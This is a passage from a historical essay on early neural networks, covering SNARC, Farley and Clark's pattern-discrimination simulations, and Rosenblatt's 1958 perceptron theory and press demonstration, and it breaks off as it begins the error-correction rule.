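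Under Hebb's rule, joint activity is enough to strengthen a connection, but SNARC also needed a reward, which the button supplied. Minsky took the idea of reward from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals by rewarding what they did. History of Information's *Marvin Minsky's SNARC, Possibly the First Artificial Self-Learning Machine* describes the units as Hebb synapses, which leaves out the role of the button.

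SNARC's task was a maze, copied from one that Claude Shannon had built for a machine made of relays, with a light standing for the rat. By Minsky's account, the machine learned slowly, and it learned some things but not others. He concluded almost at once that the theory behind it wasn't good enough. He wrote a Harvard report on the machine in January 1952, but his later recollections give no count of trials or errors. He said in 1981 that the Navy had funded the machine, and in 2011 that the Air Force had. SNARC has a strong claim to be the first neural network machine that learned, but what it learned was a route through a maze, and the accounts do not describe it sorting patterns into classes.

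### Two patterns and sixteen elements

In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, published a simulation of a randomly connected network that learned to tell two patterns apart. They ran it on the laboratory's Memory Test Computer. *Generalization of Pattern Recognition in a Self-Organizing System* (Clark and Farley, 1955) summarised the design and reported two further experiments with nets of only 16 elements.

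Each element was a threshold unit with some physiological features added. After firing, it could not fire again for a short time, and the excitation it received faded unless more arrived. Any element connected to any other with probability 0.75. Eight elements took the input and the other eight gave the output. The first training pattern, 11110000, repeatedly excited one half of the input group, and the second, 00001111, excited the other half. The output group was also divided into halves, and the net's answer was the difference between the numbers of elements firing in each. Clark and Farley wanted the first pattern to produce more firing in one half and the second to produce more in the other.

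Training worked as follows:

1. The program presents one of the patterns and checks at every instant whether the output has moved in the wanted direction.
2. If it has, every weight that has just helped to fire an element goes up by one unit.
3. If the output has moved the wrong way, those weights go down by one unit. All weights stay between 0 and 15.

The program never calculates which weights were responsible for a good result. Some weights change in the wrong direction, but over a long run the useful ones increase more often than they decrease. Clark and Farley called this "statistical cooperation". A typical net took about five minutes to train, and occasionally one failed because its random connections were unfavourable.

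In the first new experiment, they made the training patterns noisy by flipping each digit with a fixed probability, which ranged from about 0.06 to 0.25 in different runs. All but one or two of about half a dozen nets still learned.

The second experiment tested generalisation. Clark and Farley trained nets on the two clean patterns, switched off all further changes, and presented every one of the 256 possible inputs, which took the computer about 45 minutes per net. They expected a net to classify a new pattern by whichever half contained more ones. This applies to 186 of the 256 patterns, since the other 70 have equal numbers in both halves. Adding up the entries in their tables for those 186 gives:

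| Net | On the expected side | On the opposite side | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical net before training | 47 | 58 | 81 |
| First trained net | 96 | 16 | 74 |
| Second trained net | 78 | 19 | 89 |
| Third trained net, with extra noise | 96 | 27 | 63 |
| Majority vote of the three trained nets | 92 | 8 | 86 |

So the nets generalised after seeing just two examples, though they gave no clear answer to between a third and a half of these patterns. Voting produced no more right answers than the best single net did, but it removed most of the wrong ones.

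The task was also very easy. The trained nets approximated what a single threshold unit can do perfectly. With weights of 1 on the first four inputs, −1 on the last four and a threshold of 1, the unit fires exactly when the first half has more ones than the second.

Clark and Farley argued that the same principle would extend to pictures. A larger net trained on a horizontal and a vertical bar should also separate horizontal from vertical rows of dots, because each row lies mostly within one of the bars. They did not run this experiment, and they assumed that some other mechanism would first centre the picture. Their nets needed one because similarity depended on which inputs were lit, so a square moved halfway across a retina would count as a different figure. Pitts and McCulloch had designed such a mechanism, though it did not learn. Rosenblatt later called Clark and Farley's mechanism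 for generalising essentially identical to the one in simple perceptrons, and he credited their 1954 work as the first successful simulation of learning in a statistically connected network.

That credit is justified for pattern discrimination. The 1955 work with noisy patterns added learning from varied examples of a class and a test on unfamiliar inputs. Willis Ware chaired the conference session where Clark presented his work with Farley, and placed it at the most primitive of the three levels of learning on the programme. He warned the audience against "Giant Brain" publicity and thought the phrase "learning machines" a misnomer, since the program did the learning. Walter Pitts was one of the two invited commentators.

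### Unreliable parts and random wiring

McCulloch later wrote, in *Anastomotic Nets Combating Noise*, that John von Neumann's work on building reliable computers from less reliable components had exposed the inadequacy of the assumptions of 1943. Von Neumann lectured on the problem in 1952 and published his results in 1956. His remedy was redundancy. Suppose three copies of a circuit each give a wrong answer with probability ε, independently of one another, and a further element takes the majority. At least two copies must fail for the vote to go wrong, which happens with probability

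3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

If each of three copies fails once in 100 times, their majority vote is wrong only about three times in 10,000. But the element that takes the vote can fail too, and if it fails as often as the copies, most of the benefit disappears. Von Neumann therefore carried each signal on a bundle of many lines and corrected the bundle after each step with many majority elements working in parallel, so that the result did not depend on any single element.

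This protects a network whose wiring diagram the designer already has. Anatomists had no wiring diagram of the brain, and many theorists doubted that the genes contained one. Karl Lashley's experiments suggested that memories were spread through the cortex and that most parts of it could stand in for one another. Rosenblatt wrote that his first concern in proposing the perceptron was to find a mechanism behind these findings. He criticised models with exact wiring because they needed a precision that the brain seems to lack. In some of them, one wrong connection would stop the whole system from working.

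The alternative was to specify a network only statistically. In 1948 Alfonso Shimbel and Anatol Rapoport gave probability distributions for the thresholds, the types of synapse and the origins of the connections, and derived an equation for the probability that a neuron at a given place fires at a given time. Rosenblatt regarded this as the first systematic analysis of a whole class of randomly organised networks. Their analysis covered how activity spreads and whether it settles down, but not learning.

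In 1958 Rosenblatt wrote that he was building on the position of Hebb, Friedrich Hayek, Albert Uttley and W. Ross Ashby. Hayek, better known as an economist, treated recognising the attributes of a stimulus as a problem of classification. This view inspired Uttley to design a classifying machine that would give it a more rigorous form. Ashby, a British psychiatrist, argued in *Design for a Brain* (1952) that one has to analyse an organism together with its environment and the rules by which they interact, and he showed experimentally that chance mechanisms can produce adaptive behaviour. In the position Rosenblatt drew from these four, connections are largely random at birth and differ between individuals. Activity then causes lasting changes in the connections, so that similar stimuli come to excite the same responding cells. Reward or punishment can help or hinder this process.

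The psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued against Hebb that if everyone's brain uses different circuits to recognise a triangle, no detailed model of the circuits can ever predict behaviour. Rosenblatt answered with a comparison to statistical mechanics, which derives dependable laws about a gas from the disorderly motion of its molecules. He accepted that brains must combine some specific wiring with some random wiring, in proportions nobody knew. To support the comparison, he needed equations that would predict how well a randomly wired network learns, given its size, its thresholds and the number of its connections. Neither Farley and Clark nor the IBM group had tried to analyse their nets mathematically. Symbolic logic was of little help with wiring known only on average, so Rosenblatt turned to probability theory.

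## 1957 and 1958: Rosenblatt's statistical theory of the perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt came to neural networks from psychology. Born in 1928, he studied social psychology at Cornell, did research on schizophrenia, and built a special-purpose computer to analyse the data for his 1956 doctoral thesis. By then he thought psychology needed a physical account of memory before it could have sound theories of much else. Nagy (2011) dates his first report on the subject, *The Perceptron, A Perceiving and Recognizing Automaton*, to January 1957. The Office of Naval Research began supporting the project that July. A full technical report followed in January 1958, and in November Rosenblatt published a shorter version in *Psychological Review*.

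The perceptron in the 1958 paper differs from the one in textbooks, which is usually a single threshold unit that adjusts its weights after each mistake. The 1958 machine has responses that compete with one another, and most of its learning rules do not depend on whether it has made a mistake. The theory predicts how likely the machine is to be right, but does not guarantee that it will ever stop making errors.

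### Memory without stored pictures

Rosenblatt began with a dispute about memory. On one view, the brain stores coded images of what it has seen and recognises a thing by comparing it with them. Anyone who knew the code could in principle reconstruct the original pictures. On the other view, which he traced to British empiricism, the brain may keep no images. Experience instead opens new pathways, leaving a preference for one response over another. A familiar picture sets off its response along these pathways, without a separate step of looking it up.

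Rosenblatt took the second position, which he called "connectionist". It implies that nobody could reliably recover the training pictures from a trained perceptron. It also implies that removing some of the cells should make all memories slightly worse rather than wipe out any one of them, because each association draws on a large share of the cells.

Rosenblatt did not think that refining the logical networks of McCulloch and Pitts could produce such a system. He thought a different principle was needed, and he called his alternative the theory of statistical separability. Two classes of pictures are statistically separable if, on average, they activate sets of cells that are different enough for past experience to favour the right response.

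### Competing responses

In the full design, the retina feeds a projection area, where each unit samples points clustered around one spot. This makes the units sensitive to contours. The projection area feeds the association area through random connections. For most of his calculations, Rosenblatt left out the projection area and used the simpler three-stage network, with A-units wired at random to the retina.

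Each response unit takes its input from a large random set of A-units, called its source set. An active response inhibits all the A-units outside its own source set, which cuts off the input to the other responses. When a picture appears, A-units at first fire throughout the association area, and no response is active. The response with the strongest input then gains a slight lead and suppresses the others.

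"Strongest" can mean having the largest sum of inputs or the largest average. Rosenblatt found that comparing averages usually worked better, because a sum also depends on how many units happen to fire in each source set.

### Three ways to gain value

Learning changes an A-unit's "value", V, meaning the strength or frequency of the impulses it sends out, or their chance of getting through. The value belongs to the A-unit and not to a connection, so a unit in several source sets sends impulses of the same value to each set's response. V was the theory's only hypothetical quantity. Rosenblatt (1958) conceded in the Cornell laboratory's magazine, *Research Trends*, that V had no identified counterpart in the brain, and suggested that its fluctuations would be too small and erratic for physiologists to have noticed.

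He analysed three rules for changing it. In the alpha system, a unit gains a fixed amount whenever it is active and keeps the gain. In the beta system, each source set gains value at a constant rate, and the active units share the gain. In the gamma system, active units gain at the expense of inactive ones in the same set. Suppose the winning response has a source set of ten A-units, and a picture activates two of them. If the beta system's fixed gain is 4, one unit of time has these effects:

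| System | Each active unit | Each inactive unit | Whole source set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Beta | +2 | 0 | +4 |
| Gamma | +1 | −0.25 | 0 |

The choice of system matters when the training is uneven. If an experimenter shows an alpha system 300 squares and 100 circles, the source set for squares ends up with more total value, which biases the machine towards answering "square". The beta system gives every set the same gain, including sets whose response is not active, but its total value keeps growing. Rosenblatt calculated that this growth magnifies small statistical differences and makes the beta system even less reliable than the alpha system. The gamma system holds each set's total constant. When trained on unequal numbers of pictures, it performs as well as an alpha system that compares averages and was trained on equal numbers.

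None of these rules corrects errors. Like Hebb's rule, they strengthen wrong responses as well as correct ones. The perceptron can learn the right answer only because the experimenter forces the correct response during training, so that the rules strengthen the right units.

Rosenblatt also described "bivalent" systems, in which an active unit can lose value. Under positive reinforcement, active units gain value if their response is on and lose value if it is off. Negative reinforcement reverses both changes. The machine can then learn by trial and error as an experimenter rewards right answers and punishes wrong ones. This is closer to the error-correction rule of the early 1960s, but reward still changes the values after a correct answer, which the later rule does not do.

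### Pa and Pc

Rosenblatt needed two probabilities to predict how well a randomly wired machine learns. Pa is the expected proportion of A-units that a picture activates. Pc is the probability that an A-unit that responds to one picture also responds to another.

Pa follows from counting connections. Suppose each A-unit samples x points, all excitatory, and has threshold θ, and a picture lights a proportion R of a large retina. Each sampled point is then lit with probability R, and

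Pa = Σ C(x, e) Rᵉ (1 − R)ˣ⁻ᵉ

where the sum runs over every number of lit points e from θ to x, and C(x, e) is the number of ways of choosing e points out of x. With ten connections and a threshold of 5, Pa is about 0.03 if the picture lights a fifth of the retina and 0.62 if it lights half.

A large picture may activate nearly twenty times as many units as a small one. This is a problem because the perceptron works best when Pa, the proportion of A-units activated, stays near one value. Inhibitory connections reduce the difference. If each A-unit has five excitatory and five inhibitory connections and a threshold of 2, Pa is about 0.11 for the smaller picture and 0.17 for the larger.

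Pc depends on how much two pictures overlap. Take again the A-units with ten excitatory connections and a threshold of 5, and two pictures that each light a fifth of the retina:

| Share of lit points in common | Pc |
|---|---|
| None | less than 0.001 |
| One fifth | 0.03 |
| One half | 0.17 |
| Three quarters | 0.41 |
| All | 1 |

Two pictures with no lit points in common can activate the same A-unit, because the unit may happen to sample enough points from each. When the pictures share a fifth of their points, which is the average overlap between unrelated pictures, Pc equals Pa. When they share more, an A-unit that has responded to one picture is more likely than other units to respond to the second.

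Raising the threshold helps the machine tell similar pictures apart. At a threshold of 10, an A-unit fires only if all its sampled points are lit, so very few A-units fire at all. Pc for two pictures that share half their points falls to 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so what the machine learns about one hardly carries over to the other.

### From one square to another

*Research Trends* published a four-step example, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose there are two source sets of 100 A-units, and every picture activates 20 units in each. Suppose also that Pc averages 0.3 for two squares and 0.1 for a square and a circle.

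1. The experimenter shows a square and forces the response "square". Twenty units in the square set gain 1 each.
2. The experimenter shows a circle and forces "circle". Twenty units in the circle set gain 1 each.
3. The first square appears again. The same 20 units fire in the square set, so its signal is 20 higher than before training. Of the 20 units that fire in the circle set, about two also responded to the circle, so that signal is only 2 higher.
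4. A new square appears. About six of the 20 active units in the square set have gained value, against about two in the circle set. The machine is likely to answer "square".

The last step can easily go wrong after so little training, for instance if the new square falls where the circle was. Rosenblatt said the machine would first need to be shown a sample of each class, perhaps 100 to 200 squares in various positions and angles.

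### The learning equation

His general equation covers both recall of pictures from the training series and generalisation to new ones. In the notation of Rosenblatt's Equation 4, with n for the number of training pictures per response, the probability of preferring the correct response to a given rival is approximately

P = [1 − (1 − Pa)^Nₑ] × φ(Z)

Z = (c₁n + c₂) / √(c₃n² + c₄n)

The first factor is the chance that the picture activates at least one useful A-unit in the correct source set. Nₑ is the number of units in that set that do not also send signals to the rival response, since shared units contribute equally to both responses. If Pa is 0.03 and Nₑ is 100, this factor is about 0.95, and with several hundred units it is practically 1.

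The second factor, φ(Z), is the chance that the signal from the correct set is stronger. Z is the expected margin between the two signals divided by the margin's standard deviation, and φ(Z) is the area under the normal curve to the left of Z. An expected margin of zero gives φ(0) = 0.5, the same as guessing, while Z = 2 gives about 0.98.

The four constants depend on the network and on the pictures:

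- c₁ is the advantage that each training picture gives to other pictures of its class. It is zero if the experimenter assigns the labels at random.
- c₂ is the advantage of having trained on the test picture itself. It is always zero for generalisation.
- c₃ and c₄ describe chance variation. The c₃ part grows as fast as the advantage from training does, so it sets a limit on performance that further training cannot raise.

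In an alpha system that compares averages, the first two constants, c₁ and c₂, come from two averages of Pc. Pc₁₁ is the average between two pictures of the same class, and Pc₁₂ is the average between pictures of different classes. When a new square appears, each earlier square has given an active unit in the square set a gain of 1 with probability Pc₁₁, and each earlier circle has given an active unit in the circle set the same gain with probability Pc₁₂. The difference, Pc₁₁ − Pc₁₂, is c₁. If the machine has already trained on that square, one of the gains has probability 1 instead of Pc₁₁, which adds c₂ = 1 − Pc₁₁.

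### Random pictures and real classes

The equation shows why generalisation stays at 0.5 when the pictures are random and the labels arbitrary. For a new picture, c₁ and c₂ are both zero, so Z is also zero. For a picture the machine has already seen, c₂ still gives some advantage, but this advantage stays constant while the variation around it grows with each additional picture.

In the simplest case, each response has a separate source set of N units and is trained on n pictures, and averages decide the winner. Z is then about √((1 − Pa)N / 2n). With 1,000 units per set and Pa at 0.07, recall is about 0.98 after 100 pictures per response, 0.75 after 1,000 and 0.59 after 10,000. The perceptron can memorise arbitrary examples, but its recall gets worse as it learns more of them.

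If the labels correspond to classes of similar pictures, c₁ is no longer zero. As n grows, the fixed bonus c₂ stops mattering, and both probabilities approach

[1 − (1 − Pa)^Nₑ] × φ(c₁/√c₃)

Rosenblatt considered this shared limit a proof that perceptrons can generalise. He gave the condition for a limit better than chance as

Pc₁₁ > Pa > Pc₁₂

The gamma system shows why Rosenblatt's condition places Pa between Pc₁₂ and Pc₁₁. In this system, an A-unit gains 1 when it is active and loses an average of Pa/(1 − Pa) when it is inactive and its set's response wins. A unit that responds to the test picture therefore changes by an average of (Pc − Pa)/(1 − Pa) for each training picture. Under Rosenblatt's condition, the correct set's signal rises above its starting level and the wrong set's signal falls below it. With only two responses, the condition is stricter than necessary, because the correct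 set's signal is larger whenever Pc₁₁ exceeds Pc₁₂.

### Similarity as overlap

The pictures enter these equations only through Pa and Pc. When the A-units are wired at random to the retina, Pc depends only on how many points each picture lights and how many of those the two share, so the equations take no account of corners, edges or any other property of shape. By this measure, a square and a circle in the same place are more alike than two squares far apart.

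Such a machine can learn squares and circles at random positions because Pc rises steeply as pictures approach a perfect match. If the retina wrapped around at its edges, two squares would on average share no more lit points than a square and a circle of the same area, but their average Pc would still be higher. In the table above, two pictures that share half their points have a Pc of 0.17. If half of all pairs matched exactly and the other half shared nothing, the average overlap would be the same, but the average Pc would be 0.5. Two squares of the same size and orientation sometimes coincide exactly, and a square and a circle never do. These matches and near-matches push Pc₁₁ above Pc₁₂, so the training series has to cover the retina densely enough for a new square to land close to some of the earlier ones.

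Rosenblatt accepted that grouping by overlap put the simple design at a disadvantage in many tasks. He expected the projection area to help because it was sensitive to contours. He also held that similarity depends on the perceiving system, so the machine's grouping is legitimate even though it may differ from a person's.

### The square-circle curves

In *Research Trends* Rosenblatt published predicted learning curves for two shapes about as similar as a square and a circle. A perceptron with 100 A-units in each source set, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, should respond correctly to a picture from the training series with probability 0.92 and to a new one with probability 0.85. With unlimited training both probabilities should approach 0.887, so recall gets slightly worse as generalisation improves. Larger perceptrons do better, and he expected negligible errors on this task with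 several thousand A-units.

Rosenblatt calculated these numbers from the equation rather than measuring them on a machine. He based the parameters on measurements of the square-circle problem, but he had no exact formula for how much Pc varies from one picture or A-unit to another. He suggested setting each standard deviation at half the expected value, which he considered conservative. In the same paper, he claimed that six physical quantities are enough to predict learning, perceptual discrimination and generalisation: the numbers of excitatory and inhibitory connections per A-unit, the threshold, the proportion of responses each A-unit connects to, and the numbers of A-units and responses. But the predictions for squares and circles also needed facts about the pictures, and an estimate of variances that the theory could not yet supply.

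Even so, his main argument for the theory was reasonable. Psychologists fitted their learning equations to an animal's behaviour and refitted them when the animal or the task changed, so no result could count against them. He repeated a remark attributed to Kistiakowsky, that with seven parameters one could fit an elephant. In a perceptron, the experimenter can measure the connections and thresholds before the test begins, so a wrong prediction does count against the theory. Nobody could make the same measurements on a brain, the system he most wanted to explain. He kept this priority in his later book, calling a perceptron "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition" (Rosenblatt, 1962).

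The theory also covered machines with many responses. Performance gets worse as the number of mutually exclusive responses rises, because the correct one competes with more alternatives. Rosenblatt proposed using each pair of responses to represent one two-valued feature, such as tall or short, straight or curved. Seven such pairs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, enough to identify 100 classes. The saving depends on finding features that the machine can recognise independently. If the only usable features are of the kind "dog" or "not dog", each class needs its own response pair, and the coding offers no advantage.

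### Classes without a teacher

So far the experimenter has supplied the right answers. In *Research Trends*, Rosenblatt admitted that the first design could not form useful classes without this help. Without it, an early response strengthens the A-units that produced it. Other pictures activate some of the same units, so they become more likely to trigger that response too, and eventually the machine responds to everything in the same way.

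Rosenblatt's remedy was to let each A-unit's value decay in proportion to its size. If a unit gains 1 on a fifth of all presentations and loses 1 per cent of its value on every presentation, its value settles around 0.2/0.01 = 20 instead of growing forever. The effect of any single event also fades, to about 13 per cent of its original size after 200 presentations, so early accidents no longer have a permanent effect.

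Rosenblatt announced a theorem that a perceptron of this kind will divide the pictures of "any arbitrary environment" into meaningful classes without human training. He called the perceptron the first non-biological system known to be capable of this. The version in *Psychological Review* is narrower and concerns a random series of pictures from two dissimilar classes. If the machine reinforces all its own responses, right or wrong, it tends towards a stable state in which it gives one response to each class. In the summer of 1958 he was still running simulations of the design. The November paper reports success on an IBM 704 computer but gives no figures.

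He presented the mathematics that same month in *Two Theorems of Statistical Separability in the Perceptron*, a paper for a symposium at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the British mathematician Good (1959) wrote that two other researchers had told him Rosenblatt said at the symposium that this new work replaced his earlier mathematics and was itself incorrect. This second-hand account does not identify the mistake. Good concluded that the designs would have to be judged largely on experiments, which as far as he knew nobody had yet reported properly.

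Even a sound theorem would not guarantee classes that are "meaningful" to a person. The machine groups pictures by similarity, which in the simple design means how much they overlap on the retina. If squares and circles both appear on either side of the retina, the machine may separate left from right more naturally than squares from circles. Without a teacher, it has no way to determine which division a person had in mind.

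### "The object left of the square"

Towards the end of the 1958 paper, Rosenblatt discussed the perceptron's limits. He thought it could learn responses that depend on several conditions at once, such as naming a figure's colour if it appears on the left and its shape if it appears on the right. If some trace of earlier activity persisted, it could also learn patterns in time, such as sequences of sounds. But he expected it generally to fail when the answer depends on a relation between two things, as in naming the object to the left of a square or picking out the pattern that came before a circle. He compared the perceptron to the neurologist Kurt Goldstein's brain-damaged patients, who could deal with concrete things but not abstractions.

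Rosenblatt did not prove this limit, but it fits the way his simple design measures similarity, which is by how much two pictures overlap. When a star and a square to its right move together across the retina, the relation between them stays the same, though the new picture may share no lit points with the old one. Swapping the two shapes reverses the relation but leaves most of the lit points unchanged. A machine that generalises by overlap will therefore tend to group the wrong pictures together.

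He concluded that statistical separability alone was not enough for such abstractions, and that they seemed to require a system "more advanced in principle than the perceptron". In *Research Trends* he was more hopeful about language, which depends heavily on relations between words. He suggested that a perceptron coupled to a conventional digital computer might one day overcome the remaining obstacles of grammar and syntax and translate speech, but he warned against expecting practical applications in the immediate future.

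## July 1958: what the public was told

On 7 July 1958 the Office of Naval Research showed the perceptron to the press. The event took place at the United States Weather Bureau in Suitland, Maryland, just outside Washington, according to Dobson and Mosteirin's *Perceptron* (2025), which misprints the year as 1959. Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network* places it in Washington. Rosenblatt, four days short of his thirtieth birthday, ran the demonstration. Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the project's funding at the Office of Naval Research, also took part.

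Nobody had built a perceptron to show, so Rosenblatt simulated one on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704, a general-purpose computer that cost $2,000,000. The simulation calculated the signals of one unit after another. The Navy said it would build the first real machine in about a year, for about $100,000. According to Dobson and Mosteirin, the Navy spent $40,000 on the project in 1958 and planned to spend $100,000 in 1959.

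Later accounts often confuse the simulation with the machine. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* treats a New York Times headline of 13 July, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", as a description of the Mark I, the room-sized machine with 400 light sensors that Rosenblatt's group finished later. Guinness World Records lists the perceptron as the first artificial neural network, although Minsky's SNARC and the simulations by Farley and Clark came earlier.

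### Ninety-seven out of a hundred

The computer read punched cards, some marked with a square on the left and others on the right, and had to learn to respond differently to the two kinds. The New York Times reported on this twice, with different figures.

The first report, a news-agency story, appeared on 8 July. In the version retold in Visionary Marketing's *Perceptron*, the machine made no distinction between the cards for the first fifty trials, then began to register "Q" for squares on the left and "O" for squares on the right. The second, which Olazaran quotes, appeared on 13 July. It says the computer saw 100 squares and was right in 97 of 100 trials and, according to Rosenblatt, had learned the difference after only 30 to 40 squares. Herbert Nichols gave the same figures in the *Christian Science Monitor*.

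Neither newspaper explained the discrepancy. The 13 July report attributes its figures to "one experiment", so they may come from a different run than the one the agency's reporter described. A retelling that combines fifty learning trials with a score of 97 mixes two accounts.

The 97 correct answers can't have come from the first hundred squares the machine saw. If it was guessing for the first 30, it would have got about 15 of those wrong, and it made only three mistakes in all. Nichols's account, in which the machine viewed about 100 squares before going through 100 trials, makes more sense. Luck could not explain the score, since the chance of guessing at least 97 out of 100 correctly is less than one in 10²⁴. But none of these accounts mentions whether the trial squares were new, so the score could measure either memory or generalisation. They also don't give the number of A-units or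 the size of the squares.

### Learning left from right

The simulated network learned from examples to tell whether a square was on the left or the right. No programmer had given it a rule for which points were on the left, and this was a real result for a randomly wired network. But the task was about the easiest Rosenblatt could have chosen. Two squares on the left often share lit points, while a square on the left and one on the right share none if each stays within its own half. The perceptron treated overlapping pictures as similar, so its measure of similarity already favoured the correct answer. A single threshold unit could do the task perfectly, and Clark and Farley's nets of 16 elements had learned much the same distinction three years earlier.

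Every card carried a square, so the machine never had to recognise the shape, and circles or scribbles would have worked just as well. Olazaran adds that if triangles and squares of about the same size had appeared at random on either side, the perceptron could not have told them apart. Rosenblatt's theory instead predicted that a perceptron could separate such shapes after enough training, though less reliably, but the left-right experiment did not test this.

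It is also unclear whether anyone gave the machine the right answers during training. If Rosenblatt forced the machine to give the correct responses, the headline about a brain that teaches itself was wrong. If he used his newer design, which was supposed to form classes without help, left and right were the classes that a machine relying on overlap would form most easily. Nichols wrote of 97 per cent "consistency", which would fit a machine that chose its own labels, but he may not have used the word so precisely. Dobson and Mosteirin think the publicity played down the role of training.

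Rosenblatt told the reporters that he could explain the machine's learning only in highly technical terms, but that the computer had undergone a "self-induced change in the wiring diagram". This was a poor summary of his own theory, because the perceptron's wiring stays fixed and only the values of the A-units change. On the IBM 704, those values were numbers in the computer's memory.

### Who predicted what

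The report of 8 July opened with the sentence that later writers quote most. That sentence called the simulation "the embryo of an electronic computer" and said the Navy expected the finished device to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Other predictions followed, and some appeared again on 13 July, attributed to Rosenblatt. The table compares these predictions with what Rosenblatt wrote that summer in *Research Trends*, his laboratory's magazine.

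| Prediction | Whom the Times named | Rosenblatt in *Research Trends* |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | The Navy | No such prediction |
| Talk | The Navy | Possible, as the output of a future translating machine |
| See | The Navy | The purpose of the project |
| Write | The Navy | Possible, as the output of a future translating machine |
| Reproduce itself | The Navy; Rosenblatt, "in principle" | No such prediction |
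| Be conscious of its existence | The Navy; Rosenblatt, "in principle" | No such prediction |
| Recognise people and call out their names | Nobody on 8 July; Rosenblatt on 13 July | Can distinguish human profiles; faces still need study |
| Translate speech instantly | Nobody on 8 July; Rosenblatt on 13 July, after one more "difficult step" | One stage beyond what now seems attainable |
| Read print and handwriting, respond to speech | Rosenblatt | Possible in principle |
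| Explore other planets | Rosenblatt | Possible, as a "robot passenger" |

The predictions about reproduction and consciousness changed most between Rosenblatt's remarks and the report's opening sentence. Later in the report, as Dobson and Mosteirin quote it, Rosenblatt said that brains that could copy themselves on an assembly line and knew they existed were possible in principle. The opening sentence turned this remark about what some future machine might do into something the Navy expected of the device it was paying for. Nobody is on record as having said that a perceptron would walk. The passages that Dobson and Mosteirin and Olazaran quote do not name any Navy official as the source of the expectation, so either the Navy's announcement or the reporter may have turned the possibility into a forecast.

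On 8 July the Times introduced the predictions about naming people and translating speech only with "it was predicted". Five days later it attributed both to Rosenblatt, without the words "in principle". According to the 8 July report, he also said that the perceptron would be the first device to think as the human brain does, and that, like a person, it would make mistakes at first and grow wiser with experience.

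Other newspapers went further. One ran the headline "Shades of Frankenstein!". The *Daily Boston Globe* reported that the Navy was well on the way to an electronic robot that could think, and that such devices might be important to the defence of the West. Nichols suggested that the perceptron might one day help American leaders respond to Soviet advances. These reports appeared less than a year after the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite.

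### The New Yorker and the scientific paper

In December, *The New Yorker* published a conversation with Rosenblatt. The magazine said that the first perceptron had yet to be built, but called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain ever devised. Rosenblatt told the interviewer that Yovits disapproved of "all the loose talk" about mechanical brains and preferred to call the machine a self-organising system, which Rosenblatt said was exactly what any brain is. When asked what the perceptron could not do, he named love, hope and despair.

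A month earlier he had given a much more useful answer in *Psychological Review*. Rosenblatt's paper called the perceptron a "hypothetical nervous system" and discussed how a brain might store information and use it to recognise things. He expected the perceptron to fail at tasks that depend on relations between things, as translation depends on relations between words, and thought these tasks needed a more advanced system. The Times, by contrast, had reported that only one difficult step separated the perceptron from instant translation.

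Olazaran gives two examples of rhetoric from Rosenblatt's scientific writing. In the first, from the *Psychological Review* paper, Rosenblatt asks where the perceptron's capabilities actually stop. Citing this as rhetoric is unfair to him, because the question introduces his discussion of the perceptron's limits. The second example is harder to excuse. In a paper published in 1959, Rosenblatt announced "a machine which is capable of having original ideas", a claim as bold as anything in the newspapers.

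### "A press agent's dream"

In Pamela McCorduck's 1979 history of artificial intelligence, *Machines Who Think*, an unnamed scientist remembers Rosenblatt as "a press agent's dream" and "a real medicine man". According to the scientist, Rosenblatt claimed the perceptron could do fantastic things, and maybe it could, but his work did not prove it. Dobson and Mosteirin object that McCorduck relied mainly on researchers in symbolic AI, the rival approach, and adopted their attitude. She also quoted Woody Bledsoe, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, who said that Rosenblatt irritated many people but charmed at least as many, including Bledsoe.

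Yovits defended the publicity when Olazaran interviewed him about thirty years later. He said people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had thought that Rosenblatt mainly wanted press coverage, and had disparaged both him and the Navy for supporting him. Yovits denied this and argued that a government agency needs public support and that the public has a right to know what it is doing. "If you do something good, you should publicise it," he said. Olazaran agrees that such announcements are a normal and necessary part of research, and he doesn't accept that Rosenblatt's claims justified the hostility that followed. Yovits's argument is a good reason to hold a press event, but it doesn't address the predictions the Navy and Rosenblatt chose to make there.

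In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), Rosenblatt gave three main reasons for the negative reactions to his work. The first he listed was the lack of mathematical rigour in his own preliminary reports. Another was the press, which he wrote had handled the story with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He cited a headline from Tulsa, Oklahoma, that read "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks".

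Press reports are weak evidence of what a scientist said. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and he denied having said it. The Times may also have misreported some of Rosenblatt's remarks. His own writing is better evidence, and it supports part of the case against him.

Rosenblatt himself used the phrase "without any human training or control", which Dobson and Mosteirin attribute to a reporter who had misunderstood the demonstration. It appears in the first paragraph of his article in *Research Trends*, where he announced that the world was about to witness the birth of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings in this way. The claim depended on his theorem about perceptrons that form classes unaided, which he was still testing by simulation. Yet the article states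 that "all main predictions of the theory are substantiated" without giving any measured results.

Rosenblatt was more careful about applications in print than in the Times. After listing translators, automatic pilots and robot explorers, he wrote that such speculation could not really be evaluated yet. An A-unit would first have to cost a few hundredths of what it did then, and the next stage might take two to ten years. Open Book Collective's *Perceptron*, a publisher's summary of Dobson and Mosteirin's book, blames the perceptron's financial supporters, the press and its inventor for overselling it. That is about right for July 1958, although they exaggerated different things. The newspapers invented the monsters, the Navy or the agency's reporter promised a walking, conscious machine, and Rosenblatt claimed that a perceptron would need no teacher.

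## 1960 to 1965: the error-correction rule and the proof that it converges

Rosenblatt's learning rules of 1958 changed the perceptron whether or not it had answered correctly. The error-correction rule, which changes it only after a mistake, dates from 1960, although many, including Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013) in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, trace it to the 1958 paper. Rosenblatt (1961) gives the fullest early account in the report that became *Principles of Neurodynamics*, where he treats how much a connection changes and what triggers the change as separate choices. His elementary perceptron has one response unit, which answers + or −, and learning adjusts the weight on the connection from each A-unit to that unit.

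The error-correction rule works like this:

1. Show a pattern and add up the weights of the active inputs.
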